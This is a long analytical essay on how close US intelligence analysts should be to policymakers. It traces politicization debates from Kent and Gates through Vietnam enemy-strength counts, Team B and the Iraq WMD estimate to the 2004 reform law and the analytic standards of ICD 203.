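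In the de Gaulle example, an opportunity paper would give both the 70 percent and the 30, explain what produces the difference, set out the drawbacks of each course, and leave the choice to the official. Davis thought no question from a policymaker was unprofessional so long as the answer rested on a tough-minded weighing of evidence and serious consideration of alternatives. During wars, military commanders already asked analysts how to put pressure on an enemy's leaders, and he saw no reason for analysts to refuse similar questions in peacetime.

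An analyst can still steer the decision without recommending anything, by choosing which policy tools to list and which drawbacks to mention. The questions also bias the analysis, because a paper on how to make a policy succeed takes the policy's aim for granted. An office that commissions ten such papers may never ask whether the aim is achievable. Davis's remedy was to have analysts deliver the full assessment first, including any bad news, and then add a paper on what could be done. He expected officials to listen more readily to what the United States "can't do" if they also heard what it "can do", but the remedy depends on their reading both papers.

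Davis wanted to keep the separate agency, though he suggested that an analyst might join a policy office for a week or even a day to help draft a policy, provided that nobody then presented the result as intelligence. He thought the country still needed specialists with time to study subjects that might suddenly become important, and a unit outside the departments competing to influence the president. He also argued that Congress would trust analysts only if they were independent enough of the administration, a reason Kent had largely overlooked.

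By 1996 official opinion had moved toward the critics. A task force of the Council on Foreign Relations called irrelevance "arguably" a bigger problem than politicization, and a commission created by Congress and led by former defense secretary Harold Brown reached the same conclusion. The commission quoted a witness who said an analyst in no danger of being politicized was probably not doing his job.

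The witness was Davis, who also belonged to another of the groups that called for closer ties that year. Paul Wolfowitz, whom Davis had interviewed on the subject, was on the Brown commission. Two former heads of analysis, Richard Kerr of the CIA and Morton Abramowitz of the State Department, sat on both the Council's task force and a similar one at the Twentieth Century Fund. These people knew the problem well, but several reports by overlapping groups are weaker evidence than the same number of independent inquiries.

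### What two policymakers used

Davis's interviews with officials of the first Bush administration show more directly what policymakers read. Robert Blackwill handled European and Soviet affairs on the NSC staff in 1989 and 1990, when communist governments were collapsing across Eastern Europe. He told Davis, in *A Policymaker's Perspective On Intelligence Analysis*, that he had not read a single National Intelligence Estimate in those two years, and that he knew of nobody else at the NSC who had, apart from Gates. He said he skipped them because "there was no penalty to be paid". He was often at his desk from seven in the morning until ten at night, and not reading an estimate never kept him from getting his work done. He spent about 60 seconds on the daily paper the CIA produced for a wider readership, mainly to see what Congress might leak.

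Blackwill nevertheless relied heavily on the CIA's European analysts. He knew the diplomatic issues thoroughly and found it absurd to get a memo explaining why the German foreign minister was coming to Washington when he had spent weeks preparing the agenda. But he did not have time to follow German or Italian domestic politics, which affected how his counterparts would behave, so the analysts briefed him on it. When he traveled, they worked late so that a cable written for him would be waiting in the morning. He also described possible American initiatives to them in his office and asked how a particular government would respond. Their answers were contingent predictions of the kind Kendall had wanted.

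The analysts did all this without leaving the CIA. Their separate status was part of what attracted Blackwill. He thought the State Department's intelligence bureau worked for the secretary of state and would be less willing to support a White House official. He also expected CIA analysts to keep his ideas out of the newspapers. The general-audience papers did not meet his needs, but he did not blame organizational separation for that.

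When asked about politicization, Blackwill said that close professional relationships "encouraged frankness", and that the analysts told him about setbacks. His testimony is useful, but an official cannot easily know what an analyst decided not to tell him. Davis had also sought out Blackwill as an exemplary case, and Blackwill doubted that any of his colleagues had received similar support.

Wolfowitz, under secretary of defense for policy from 1989 to 1993, went further. Davis's *Paul Wolfowitz on Intelligence Policy-Relations* reports his view that policy and intelligence both work better the closer they are. As the State Department's senior official for East Asia in the 1980s, he had held regular informal meetings of policymakers, analysts and collectors. He partly credited these exchanges for the peaceful end of the Marcos dictatorship in the Philippines. When discussing tactics, the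 analysts explained which course they would take and why, which in practice went a step beyond opportunity analysis.

Wolfowitz criticized written estimates for faults that had less to do with distance, and analysts could correct all of them from a separate agency. He disliked conclusions without the evidence behind them, compromise language that hid disagreements, and the habit of dismissing unlikely dangers. He said assessments should be "tools" for making a decision, not "weapons" for settling a policy debate by decree. A November 1989 estimate on Iraqi foreign policy had no influence on his planning for a possible Iraqi attack on neighboring countries. He blamed the analysts for concentrating on the most likely outcome when an unlikely one would be so damaging, but not for failing to predict the invasion of Kuwait the following August, since Saddam Hussein might not yet have planned it.

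He also describes a meeting that autumn at which President Bush asked whether Saddam had changed his character. Kerr, then the CIA's deputy director, answered with a long recitation of facts suggesting that he had not. Bush, for other reasons, went ahead with a policy of trying to moderate Saddam's behavior, even though the CIA had answered his own question in person and in time. Kent had predicted such outcomes in the 1960s. Critics therefore cannot treat every ignored assessment as proof that the analysts were too far from policymakers.

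Wolfowitz was "offended" by analysts who claimed objectivity for themselves and assumed that policymakers were biased. He compared policymakers to surgeons, who do not last long if they ignore what they see when they cut a patient open. The comparison fits officials who can still change course quietly better than those who have made a public commitment, which, Rovner argues, gives leaders a motive to press for agreement. By 2002 Wolfowitz was deputy secretary of the Defense Department, whose Office of Special Plans passed on raw reports about Iraq without going through the analysts.

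### The charge since 2020

In a 2020 essay, Brown attacks Kent directly, calling the standard model flawed from the start because it casts analysts as scholars who hand judgments down to officials and share none of the risk. He wants the intelligence officer, rather than the paper, to be the product. He argues that analysts can work closely with officials and still give them bad news, as doctors and lawyers do with their clients. He also thinks most politicization takes place after a decision, when officials pick out the intelligence that supports it. If so, analysts might reduce it by joining the discussion earlier and helping officials reach a better decision.

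The comparison with doctors is weak because a patient generally wants to know what is wrong with him, while a leader who has already sold a policy to the public may only want analysts to endorse it.

Brown's main historical example is the 1962 estimate on Cuba. He argues that Kent's analysts misjudged Khrushchev because they worked too independently of policy to appreciate how provocative he found the American missiles in Turkey. But the president's experts on the Soviet Union, who were much closer to the decisions, had also believed the estimate, which makes it hard to attribute the error to the analysts' distance from policy.

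Gomez argues that 75 years of "strict separation" have made analysis increasingly irrelevant, but some of his evidence points the other way. In a 2023 survey he cites, policymakers reported exceptionally high satisfaction with intelligence, and 73 percent used it daily. More than half said it influenced policy decisions frequently or more often, though it affected their daily decisions less often. They also had plenty of alternatives, and named news media more often than the intelligence agencies as a source of day-to-day information. The survey suggests that intelligence has more competition than it used to, which is a milder problem than irrelevance.

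The separation has also been less strict than Gomez and Brown imply. In *Bridging the Intelligence-Policy Divide*, a 1994 report on a seminar of intelligence officers and policymakers, Barry, Davis and colleagues blamed some failures on poor communication between the two groups. But they also described close relations as "the new orthodoxy", which had replaced the older preference for keeping a distance. By then CIA analysts regularly served in policy offices and wrote memos on request. Critics who blame the Kent model for today's problems are therefore partly describing a system that has already moved toward the Gates model.

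A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, proposes changing the written standards of analysis instead of moving the analysts. Its author notes that relevance is fifth among the nine tradecraft standards in ICD 203, on page six of eight, and wants it listed first. The author argues that commercial firms now sell AI-generated analysis to officials, so agencies that do not serve those officials quickly will lose them. The author also wants stronger safeguards of objectivity, because the agencies have rigorous methods that many competitors lack, but concedes that speed and relevance will sometimes make analysis less rigorous.

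In a 2002 article that Gomez quotes, Carmen Medina, a former senior CIA manager, wrote that analysts who care about having an impact become less neutral, because their customers' interests determine which topics they study and which aspects of them. She accepted this loss of neutrality. Pherson and Pherson cite her later distinction between neutrality, which implies some distance from the client, and integrity, which means giving the most complete answer even if the client does not want it.

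Her distinction is compatible with a rule that the same authors quote, that policy preferences must never determine intelligence judgments. Officials can choose the questions as long as they don't influence the answers. But, as Pillar found before the Iraq war, even scrupulous answers to a lopsided set of questions can produce a lopsided picture.

### Three kinds of distance

In these arguments, "closer" can refer to physical, organizational or career distance. Physical distance depends on where analysts sit and how often they see policymakers. Organizational distance depends on whose agency they belong to and who approves the text of an assessment. Career distance depends on who can promote, reassign or fire them. Kent worried mainly about analysts whose boss made policy, which involves both organizational and career distance. Much of what Gates and Blackwill wanted was contact, which is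 mostly a matter of physical distance.

| Arrangement | Physical | Organizational | Career |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department researchers, 1946 | Inside the regional policy bureaus | Under the assistant secretaries who ran policy | In the hands of those policy bureaus |
| Office of National Estimates after 1961 | Across the river at Langley | Separate agency; its director owned the text | Inside the CIA, whose director the president chose |
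| Blackwill's European analysts, 1989–90 | At the CIA, in constant contact with him | Separate agency | Inside the CIA |
| Gomez's proposal, 2023 | At desks beside policymakers | Home agency, which also reviews their work | Home agency |

Gomez's is the most careful modern proposal because it is meant to close the first of these distances while keeping the other two. Analysts would sit permanently in policy offices, attend the daily meetings, and help with talking points and option papers, but they would still not advocate a particular policy. Their home agency would evaluate and promote them, check the quality of their work, and eventually bring them back. It would also keep other analysts at headquarters for long-range studies.

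An embedded analyst's home agency would find it harder to keep control of his career than the plan implies. Managers at headquarters would not see most of his work, so they would probably have to ask the policymakers how he was doing. Blackwill also advised the CIA to reward analysts and managers who gained and kept access to policymakers. Because an official can end an analyst's access at any time, that rule would give the official some say over the analyst's career, even though the CIA signed every evaluation.

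Career distance also does not extend to the heads of the agencies, who serve at the president's pleasure and have power over everyone below them. In 2025 Gabbard fired the acting head of the National Intelligence Council, although he worked for no policy department.

### Whether closeness distorts analysis

Stephen Marrin, a scholar of intelligence, wrote his 2009 dissertation on how closely analysts should work with policymakers. According to Gomez, Marrin's case studies indicate that working closely with policymakers does not necessarily distort analysis, and that separating the two groups does not by itself remove bias. Marrin's sources include interviews that CIA officers held in 1977 with writers and users of analysis. Most of those interviewed thought close cooperation was essential, and one said that an analyst had to "get inside the mind of the user".

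This shows that closeness to policymakers does not always corrupt analysis. Kent claimed only that it tends to, which can be true even if many analysts resist. Testing his claim would require comparing how analysts at different distances from policymakers answered similar questions, when those policymakers were equally committed to a conclusion. Such cases are rare. Gomez also notes that there is no evidence that structural distance prevents policymakers from distorting conclusions, so neither side has proved its case.

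The British government has the closest thing to a standing alternative. Its Joint Intelligence Committee, in the Cabinet Office at the center of government, brings together the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials from the policy departments, usually every week. The policy officials help agree the assessments, whereas in the United States the agency heads approve estimates among themselves. Marrin describes the British process as a "gathering of voices within the government as a whole", although the committee keeps its assessments distinct from policy papers. The Twentieth Century Fund's task force recommended the system to Americans in 1996 and proposed controlling politicization through high analytic standards.

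The danger of this design is that an official can object to an unwelcome judgment before it is final. The design may also protect analysis, because the other departments can challenge one department's slant, and officials who have agreed to an assessment will find it awkward to dismiss it a month later. But the departments can check one another only if they want different things, and they may all prefer the same answer once the prime minister has committed the whole government to a policy.

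Britain seated policy officials with its intelligence chiefs, while the United States kept them out. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the British committee and most of the American agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. On the nuclear question, the most prominent American dissent came from the State Department's intelligence bureau, whose analysts worked in the same building as the department's policymakers and ultimately for the secretary of state. The CIA, which was further removed from policymakers in every respect, joined the majority.

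## Pressure on estimates from Vietnam to Iraq, 1967–2005

Although the CIA is separate from the policy departments, it reached the conclusion the administration wanted in the Iraq estimate, as it had on Vietnam in 1967. In the Vietnam case, it gave in even though its own analysts had better figures.

### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

The Johnson administration judged its progress in Vietnam partly by how many enemy troops were left. General William Westmoreland's headquarters in Saigon, known as MACV, kept the official count, and in mid-1967 his staff predicted that enemy losses would soon exceed replacements. The CIA analyst Sam Adams explained in his *Oral History Transcript* (1984) that the dispute over the count was about whom in South Vietnam to include as an enemy. Everyone counted the regular troops, but they disagreed about the irregulars, who were part-time guerrillas and village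 militia. MACV had kept its figure for irregulars at 112,760 through a year and a half of heavy fighting.

Adams concluded from raw reports that the true total was about twice MACV's. Harold Ford notes in the CIA's own history, *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* (1998), that Adams had more support than he later claimed. Kent's old office thought his highest figure was too high, but agreed that there were probably 250,000 to 300,000 irregulars, at least twice MACV's number.

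| Date and source | Enemy strength in South Vietnam |
|---|---|
| July 1966, national estimate | 285,000–305,000 |
| December 1966, Adams | 600,000 |
| May 1967, MACV | 292,000 |
| May 1967, CIA, to the State Department | About 500,000, perhaps more |
| November 1967, national estimate | 208,000 at most, omitting militia and political cadres |
| May 1968, MACV and the Pentagon | 280,000–330,000 |
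| May 1968, CIA | 450,000–600,000 |

MACV's officers objected to the higher numbers partly because evidence about part-timers was thin and they thought part-timers had little military value. But the cables that Ford found show they were also concerned about the press. In August 1967 General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, pointed out that adding the militia would raise the total from the 299,000 that reporters had heard to more than 420,000, and that reporters would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion". He wanted the coming national estimate to omit the militia entirely. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran the count, privately told a CIA analyst that he too believed the 500,000 figure but could not go above a command ceiling of 300,000.

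In September the CIA's director, Richard Helms, sent his special assistant for Vietnam, George Carver, to Saigon to agree on figures with MACV. Carver cabled back that MACV's officers were obviously under orders. Robert Komer, who ran the pacification program under Westmoreland, told him over dinner that the true figure was "beside the point". After three days of argument Carver gave way. The two sides agreed on 249,000, listed 85,000 political cadres separately, and gave no number for the militia.

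Adams told Carver that Westmoreland's figures were "a monument of deceit". Adams believed Helms had ordered the compromise by cable, but Carver said it was his own idea. Helms said in 1992 that he remembered no such order, but that Carver had known he wanted agreed figures and that it "didn't mean a damn" which ones. Ford thinks Helms may have been saving his influence for a more important dispute over whether the bombing of North Vietnam was working.

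In the estimate of November 13, the agencies put the enemy's military force almost 100,000 below the previous year's figure, though they had also changed what they were counting. Deep in the text, they admitted that the whole organization was considerably larger. Eight days later, Westmoreland told the National Press Club that enemy strength was steadily declining. At the end of January 1968, the enemy launched the Tet Offensive, attacking 39 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals with a force that included irregulars. MACV reported 38,600 enemy dead out of an attacking force of 77,000. A CIA officer pointed out that if 1.5 men were wounded for every man killed, there would have been 57,900 wounded, and total casualties would have exceeded the attacking force by some 19,500.

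Carver continued to defend the agreed figures as roughly right, since the enemy had been unable to sustain the offensive. The CIA's head of analysis at the time called the evidence for the higher numbers "spongy". Ford, a CIA veteran writing for the CIA, sides with the agency's working analysts, but some of his best evidence comes from the other side of the dispute. Hawkins and his former chief both testified at the trial of Westmoreland's libel suit against CBS that the ceiling had been political.

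Curlee classes the episode as direct manipulation. That fits what happened to Westmoreland's own staff, but the CIA's analysts were under no such orders, and separation largely worked as Kent had hoped. Westmoreland had no say over Adams's career, and the agency gave the State Department a figure of 500,000 for enemy strength while MACV was reporting 292,000. The CIA gave way on the estimate because Helms wanted to send the president one agreed number rather than a split estimate, although agencies had been able to record disagreement in a footnote since 1950.

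The CIA also misjudged the offensive itself, and Ford describes no order or threat behind that mistake. On December 8 Bob Layton, an analyst at its Saigon station, warned that the enemy was preparing an all-out effort that would probably decide the future course of the war. The same day, headquarters circulated a study predicting continued slow attrition. Carver forwarded Layton's paper to the White House with a note in which he called its assumptions questionable. An interagency review later attributed the surprise partly to the prevailing estimates of enemy losses and recruitment, which had "degraded our image of the enemy". Honest analysts had probably come to take for granted numbers that some officials had defended out of concern for press coverage.

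### Team B and the case for competition

Analysts had been under pressure to make the enemy in Vietnam look weak, but the CIA's critics thought analysts were themselves understating the strength of the Soviet Union. Warner cites notes of a 1969 meeting at which President Nixon complained that four years of projections had significantly underestimated Soviet weapons deployments. His complaint had some merit, since analysts in the 1960s had failed to foresee how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build.

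In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed that people outside government write a rival to the annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces. The CIA's director, William Colby, refused. His successor, George H. W. Bush, accepted the idea in 1976, when President Ford faced a challenge from the right of his own party. Three outside panels received the same secret evidence as the government's estimators. Two took up technical questions, Soviet air defenses and the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet objectives and is the one people usually mean by "Team B". Its members and advisers included Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, the young Paul Wolfowitz, and Daniel Graham. As a colonel in Saigon in 1967, Graham had defended Westmoreland's count, and he later admitted to a CIA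 analyst that he had never believed it.

There is a strong case for competing analysis, because two groups that read the same evidence from different assumptions can find out which of their conclusions come from the evidence and which from the assumptions. Repeated reviews by like-minded people had not corrected Kent's estimate on Cuba, but a rival team ordered to argue the opposite would at least have had to ask what Khrushchev stood to gain. Pipes's group made a similar criticism, accusing the estimators of counting weapons carefully and then guessing at Soviet aims by imagining what Americans would want in the same position.

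The group's own estimates were poor. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was less than half that. It had no evidence that the Soviet navy could detect submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that such a system might be in service. A 1989 CIA review found that the official estimators had also repeatedly overstated, from 1974 to 1986, how fast Soviet strategic forces would modernize. So the outsiders had pushed the estimates in the wrong direction, at least on hardware. Their defenders can point to Warsaw Pact war plans, opened after the Cold War, that assumed early and heavy use of nuclear weapons in Europe. Those plans support Pipes's view that Soviet officers thought seriously about fighting a nuclear war, but they don't show that Soviet leaders wanted one.

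In 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee criticized the selection of Team B's members, because Pipes's group represented only one segment of opinion. Analysts also learn from a contest with a single, hawkish challenger what somebody in power would like to hear, and Curlee counts the estimates of those years as a case of indirect politicization. Team B's findings reached the press within weeks of the 1976 election. That year's estimate was grimmer than earlier ones, and participants disagreed about how much of the change was due to Team B.

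Competition protects analysis only if the challengers are chosen for their expertise and the judge has no stake in the result. Bush's exercise met neither condition on the question of Soviet aims. The technical panels, which had narrower questions, caused much less trouble.

### Casey, Gates and the hearings of 1991

William Casey, who had managed Ronald Reagan's 1980 campaign, became director of the CIA in 1981 and also joined the cabinet. The agency was as separate from the policy departments as ever, but its director helped make policy.

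Casey's first quarrel with his analysts was over Soviet support for terrorism. He was dissatisfied with their draft estimate, so the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote a second one. In May 1981 the agencies issued a compromise. They agreed that Moscow helped groups that used terror, but did not agree that it directed them. Davis quotes Casey's maxim on the subject, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", and remarks that analysts can never prove a negative to an official who finds the claim plausible.

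The maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence holds only where nobody has looked or where the thing would leave no trace. If Soviet control of terrorist groups would probably have produced messages or defectors' stories, then a long search that finds none should make that control seem less likely, though it cannot rule it out. Casey was not entirely wrong about the facts, however. After the Berlin Wall fell, investigators learned that East Germany had sheltered members of the Red Army Faction, a West German terrorist group.

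The arguments became public in 1991, when the first President Bush nominated Robert Gates to run the CIA. Gates had been Casey's deputy and had advocated closer ties with policymakers. Former analysts of Soviet affairs told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he had slanted their work to suit Casey. Melvin Goodman cited a 1985 paper that made the case for Soviet involvement in the shooting of Pope John Paul II. An internal review had already faulted the paper for leaving out the case against Soviet involvement. Goodman and others also cited a May 1985 estimate that warned of Soviet opportunities in Iran, issued a few months before the administration began its secret arms sales there. Jennifer Glaudemans described an office in which people knew which conclusions would be approved. Harold Ford, who later wrote a history of the Vietnam dispute, also testified against Gates, with evident reluctance.

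Graham Fuller, who had been responsible for the Iran estimate, denied that Gates had dictated it. Douglas MacEachin, who had run the Soviet office for much of the period, also defended him. Gates answered the charges one at a time and listed papers from his years in charge that had annoyed the Reagan administration. The committee approved him by 11 votes to 4 and the full Senate by 64 to 31. Once in office, he appointed the agency's first ombudsman for politicization.

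The votes did not settle who was right. A list of unwelcome papers shows that Gates let some through, but not how many analysts never wrote theirs. *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), published by the foreign policy think tank FPRI, counts rewards and punishments, as well as hints, as indirect politicization. If Gates's critics were right, all three came from inside the CIA. Kent's rule offered no protection against pressure from inside, because it kept analysts away from officials in other departments but left them under their own managers.

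### Iraq's tubes and Curveball

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than American analysts had thought, and the analysts did not want to underestimate Iraq again. But in December 2000 they still saw no sign of major steps to restart the nuclear weapons program. The account of how they changed their minds comes mainly from the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005). Judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb led the commission.

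In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminum alloy. The CIA concluded that they were rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at great speed and so need very strong rotors. The Department of Energy, which has the government's main nuclear experts, thought the tubes poorly suited to centrifuges and noticed that their dimensions exactly matched those of an 81-millimeter rocket Iraq already made. The government's rocket experts, at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, said the tubes were most unlikely to be for rockets, which made the CIA more confident. But the Army's experts did not know the Iraqi rocket's specifications, although the Department of Energy had published its dimensions in August 2001. They apparently also did not know that Russia, Switzerland and a dozen other countries used the same alloy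 in their rockets.

The commission pointed out that this was a technical question whose answer was known or knowable at the time, not a question about the future or about Saddam Hussein's intentions.

On September 9, 2002, Senator Richard Durbin asked for a national estimate on Iraqi weapons within three weeks, though such estimates normally took several months. The agencies coordinated it in a single long session. The interagency committee of nuclear experts never managed to meet to debate the aluminum tubes. Most agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The Department of Energy rejected the argument based on the tubes but accepted the conclusion on other grounds, including reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. No other agency gave those reports much weight, and they came partly from forged documents.

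Only the State Department's INR rejected the conclusion, seeing at most a limited effort. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that by October 2002 INR's analysts also suspected that the papers on a uranium deal with Niger were fakes, while the CIA had not yet examined them. By Kent's reasoning, INR should have been among the most likely to bend, but it accepted Energy's technical judgment and, unlike Energy, drew the conclusion that followed from it. Independence was easier for INR because parts of the State Department were less supportive of the war than the Pentagon was. Its dissent therefore shows that analysts in a policy department can defy the White House, which is easier than defying their own secretary. INR did not dissent on chemical and biological weapons.

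The agencies went from saying that Iraq could have biological weapons to saying, with high confidence, that it did. They relied mainly on one source, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who claimed that Iraq was producing germs in mobile laboratories. He had talked to a foreign intelligence service, which would not let Americans meet him. The Pentagon's human intelligence service passed on almost 100 reports from him without trying to check who he was, because it considered itself a mere "conduit". Three other sources seemed to confirm his story, but one of them later recanted. In May 2002 the Pentagon issued a notice calling another a fabricator, but nobody withdrew his report, and analysts used it in the estimate five months later.

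After the invasion, an American-led team called the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons. It found that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had probably destroyed its biological weapons soon afterward. It also judged that the tubes were for rockets. The CIA formally withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004.

### What the inquiries found

The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that most of the estimate's key judgments were overstated or lacked support in the underlying intelligence. According to PBS (2004), it found no evidence that officials had tried to "coerce, influence or pressure" analysts into changing their judgments on weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reported that the committee's Democrats disputed that finding and declared a "major disagreement" with the Republicans. Silberman and Robb's commission agreed with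 the Senate majority, as the CIA's ombudsman had. The weapons analysts the commission questioned all denied that political pressure had changed their judgments. A former head of INR, the one bureau that had dissented on the nuclear program, said that policymakers had "never once applied any pressure" for a particular answer on Iraq.

This is good evidence that nobody ordered analysts to change a conclusion, but it doesn't show that they escaped the subtler pressure Pillar describes. Slate's *No Politics, Please—We're Spies* praised the commission's detail on the agencies' mistakes but called its conclusion on politicization laughable. The commission had no authority to examine how policymakers had used the intelligence. The Senate committee later examined this, and its final reports, which Crail summarized in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, found that several of the administration's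 claims about Iraqi weapons had gone beyond the available intelligence.

The commission's findings support much of the critics' case. It wrote that the expectation of war had made analysts too ready to accept dubious information. Analysts in the CIA's weapons center said that managers rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus and discouraged others. An Energy Department participant denied any pressure but said the department "did not want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its program. The national intelligence officer for the Near East, the post Pillar then held, described a "zeitgeist" that permeated the analysts' work, though he did not think it had dictated their conclusions. The commission called all this a climate, and Pillar would call some of it politicization, but they disagree less about what happened than about how much it mattered and what to call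 it.

Pillar made his criticism public in 2006. The Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth* (2006) highlights his statement that no policymaker asked him for an assessment of Iraq until a year into the war. If so, analysts had good reason to think that the decision did not depend on them. His opponents replied that he had not complained at the time. A spokesperson for one inquiry, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *(Update) "Politicized" Intelligence and the CIA*, said that its staff had interviewed more than 250 analysts, including Pillar, and that none had reported pressure. A reply in The Christian Science Monitor's *Politicizing intelligence* argued that Pillar had shown the agencies politicizing themselves, because drafts that suited the White House passed more easily through their own review, but Pillar counts this as part of indirect pressure.

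The dates support the commission's account of where the errors began. Curveball's reports started arriving in January 2000, and analysts raised their assessment of the biological threat that same year, while Bill Clinton was still president. The CIA had settled on centrifuges before September 11, 2001, and well before the campaign for war. Pressure from the Bush administration can hardly have caused these mistakes, but it may have made analysts surer of them and slower to look again. The earlier Carnegie study excerpted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) said that the shift between the older assessments and the October 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

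In a 2006 article on the official reports, the political scientist Robert Jervis said he thought the political atmosphere had discouraged critical analysis and encouraged excessive certainty. But he did not think it explained the basic error, which intelligence services in countries that opposed the war had also made. He also noted that officials had pressed hardest on Iraq's supposed links to al-Qaida, where the CIA largely resisted. The agency did worse on weapons, where analysts already believed what the administration wanted to hear.

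The British inquiries reached similar conclusions, although policy officials in Britain help to agree the assessments. Lord Butler's review found in 2004 that the Joint Intelligence Committee had not bent its judgments to suit policy, but that the government's public dossier went to the outer limits of the intelligence and left out the warnings about how thin it was. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry concluded in 2016 that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty, and that the committee should have made the uncertainty clear to Tony Blair. The inquiry found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text.

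### Distance and method

Distance from policymakers did not predict who would be right about Iraq's aluminum tubes. INR, Energy and the Army's rocket experts all belonged to policy departments, and two of the three were right, while the CIA, which belonged to none, was wrong. In 1967 the CIA's independence had produced a better number, which its director then gave up in a compromise. Under Casey, the agency's independence did not help analysts who thought their own superiors were slanting their work.

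The tubes also show that competition among experts is not enough. By 2002 the government had two teams of specialists who disagreed, which is what advocates of competing analysis want. But nobody made them compare the tubes with the Iraqi rocket, and the CIA counted the Army's opinion as confirmation without asking what it was based on. No rule about where analysts sat in the government would have caught this, but a rule requiring them to list their assumptions and say what evidence would change their minds might have.

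Better methods would not have been enough either, because some managers did not want to hear about mistakes. In late 2003 a CIA analyst who had investigated Curveball in Iraq told his superiors that Curveball had made up his story. His office director accused him of "making waves", and the agency later asked him to leave the weapons center. He told the commission that managers were worried about how a retraction would look to the CIA's leadership and "downtown", Kent's word for the policymakers.

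## The 2004 law and the analytic standards directive

In December 2004, five months after the Senate committee's report on Iraq, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, mainly in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. The act created the post of Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who replaced the CIA's director as overseer of all the intelligence agencies. Three short sections on analysis called for checks on how analysts reached and explained their judgments, without trying to change how close analysts were to policymakers.

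### What Congress required

Under section 1017, the DNI had to assign someone to ensure that agencies conducted alternative analysis where appropriate. Congress noted that this is commonly called red-team analysis, in which a second group challenges a paper's information and conclusions. It did not specify who should choose the challengers or judge the result, and those were the weak points of the Team B exercise.

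Section 1019 is more detailed. Codified as *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, it requires the DNI to assign a person or office to ensure that finished intelligence is "timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based upon all sources of available intelligence" and consistent with proper tradecraft. This official may oversee analysis in general but may not help produce any particular paper, so nobody reviews their own work. Every year the official chooses subjects and examines in detail what the agencies wrote about them.

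Congress left proper tradecraft undefined but told the reviewers to check whether analysts used all the available sources, described how reliable those sources were, expressed uncertainty properly, separated the intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments, and included alternative analyses where appropriate. The Iraq estimate had failed on most of these points.

Section 1020 gave analysts in the DNI's office an official, now called the ombuds, to whom they could take complaints. It did not cover the great majority of analysts, who worked in other agencies.

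### Versions of the directive

The DNI's office started with a general directive on managing analysis in January 2007, which the Federation of American Scientists called a "capstone" policy. The detailed rules followed on June 21, 2007, in the first version of ICD 203. That version had the same five analytic standards as today but only eight tradecraft standards. In January 2015 James Clapper, then the DNI, replaced it with a new version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which added a ninth tradecraft standard, on visual information, and a numerical scale for words of probability.

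ODNI has amended the 2015 directive twice. After a memorandum of August 2022, it made the ombuds a separate post. Under the original directive, the ombuds also headed the group in charge of analytic standards. In June 2023, ODNI required agency heads to ensure that analysts receive training in the standards every year, as Congress had demanded in December 2022. Before that, agency heads only had to ensure that their training programs covered the subject properly. Neither amendment changed the standards themselves.

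*Intelligence Community Directives*, the Federation of American Scientists' list of public directives, included no replacement for ICD 203 as of July 2026. The Senate Intelligence Committee was still treating it as the directive in force that August.

### The five analytic standards

The directive requires analysts to be objective, which means being aware of their own assumptions and using techniques that reveal and reduce bias. They must consider contrary information and watch for the influence of existing positions, including their own agency's. Earlier judgments should not keep them from reaching a different one when new developments call for it.

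Analysis must also be independent of political consideration. Nobody may distort an assessment or shape it to advocate for an audience, agenda or policy, and judgments must not be influenced by "the force of preference for a particular policy". This wording covers the analyst's preferences as well as the policymaker's, so it addresses the problem Kent had left to scholarly training.

The next two standards are more practical. Analysis must reach its readers in time for them to act on it, and it should draw on all relevant information. Analysts should point out gaps in the information and work with collectors to fill them. Timeliness can conflict with the directive's other requirements, as it did when the agencies had three weeks to write the Iraq estimate. To address this, ODNI says analysts should apply the standards in a way that suits a paper's purpose, sources, readers and deadline. This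 is sensible, but it also gives a hurried office an excuse for not fully meeting the standards.

The fifth standard is that analysis must follow the nine tradecraft standards.

### The nine tradecraft standards

Analysts should identify the sources and methods behind their judgments and describe whatever affects the sources' credibility, such as their access and motives, the age of the information, and the possibility of deliberate deception. The directive strongly encourages analysts to add a source summary statement, a short passage on how strong the sources are as a whole and which ones matter most. This standard guards against firm judgments that rest on weak sources without readers knowing it. Readers of the 2002 estimate would have learned from a frank summary that the case on biological weapons depended mainly on Curveball.

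The standard on uncertainty is the longest. Analysts should state how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgment, explain what makes them uncertain, and, where appropriate, identify developments, called indicators, that would make them more or less sure. The standard guards against false certainty and against wording so vague that readers infer different odds from it.

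Analysts should also make clear which statements are intelligence, which are assumptions and which are judgments, because otherwise later papers can repeat a guess as fact. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment is a conclusion drawn from intelligence, analysis and assumptions. If an argument depends on an assumption, or an assumption fills an important gap in the information, analysts should state the assumption openly and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

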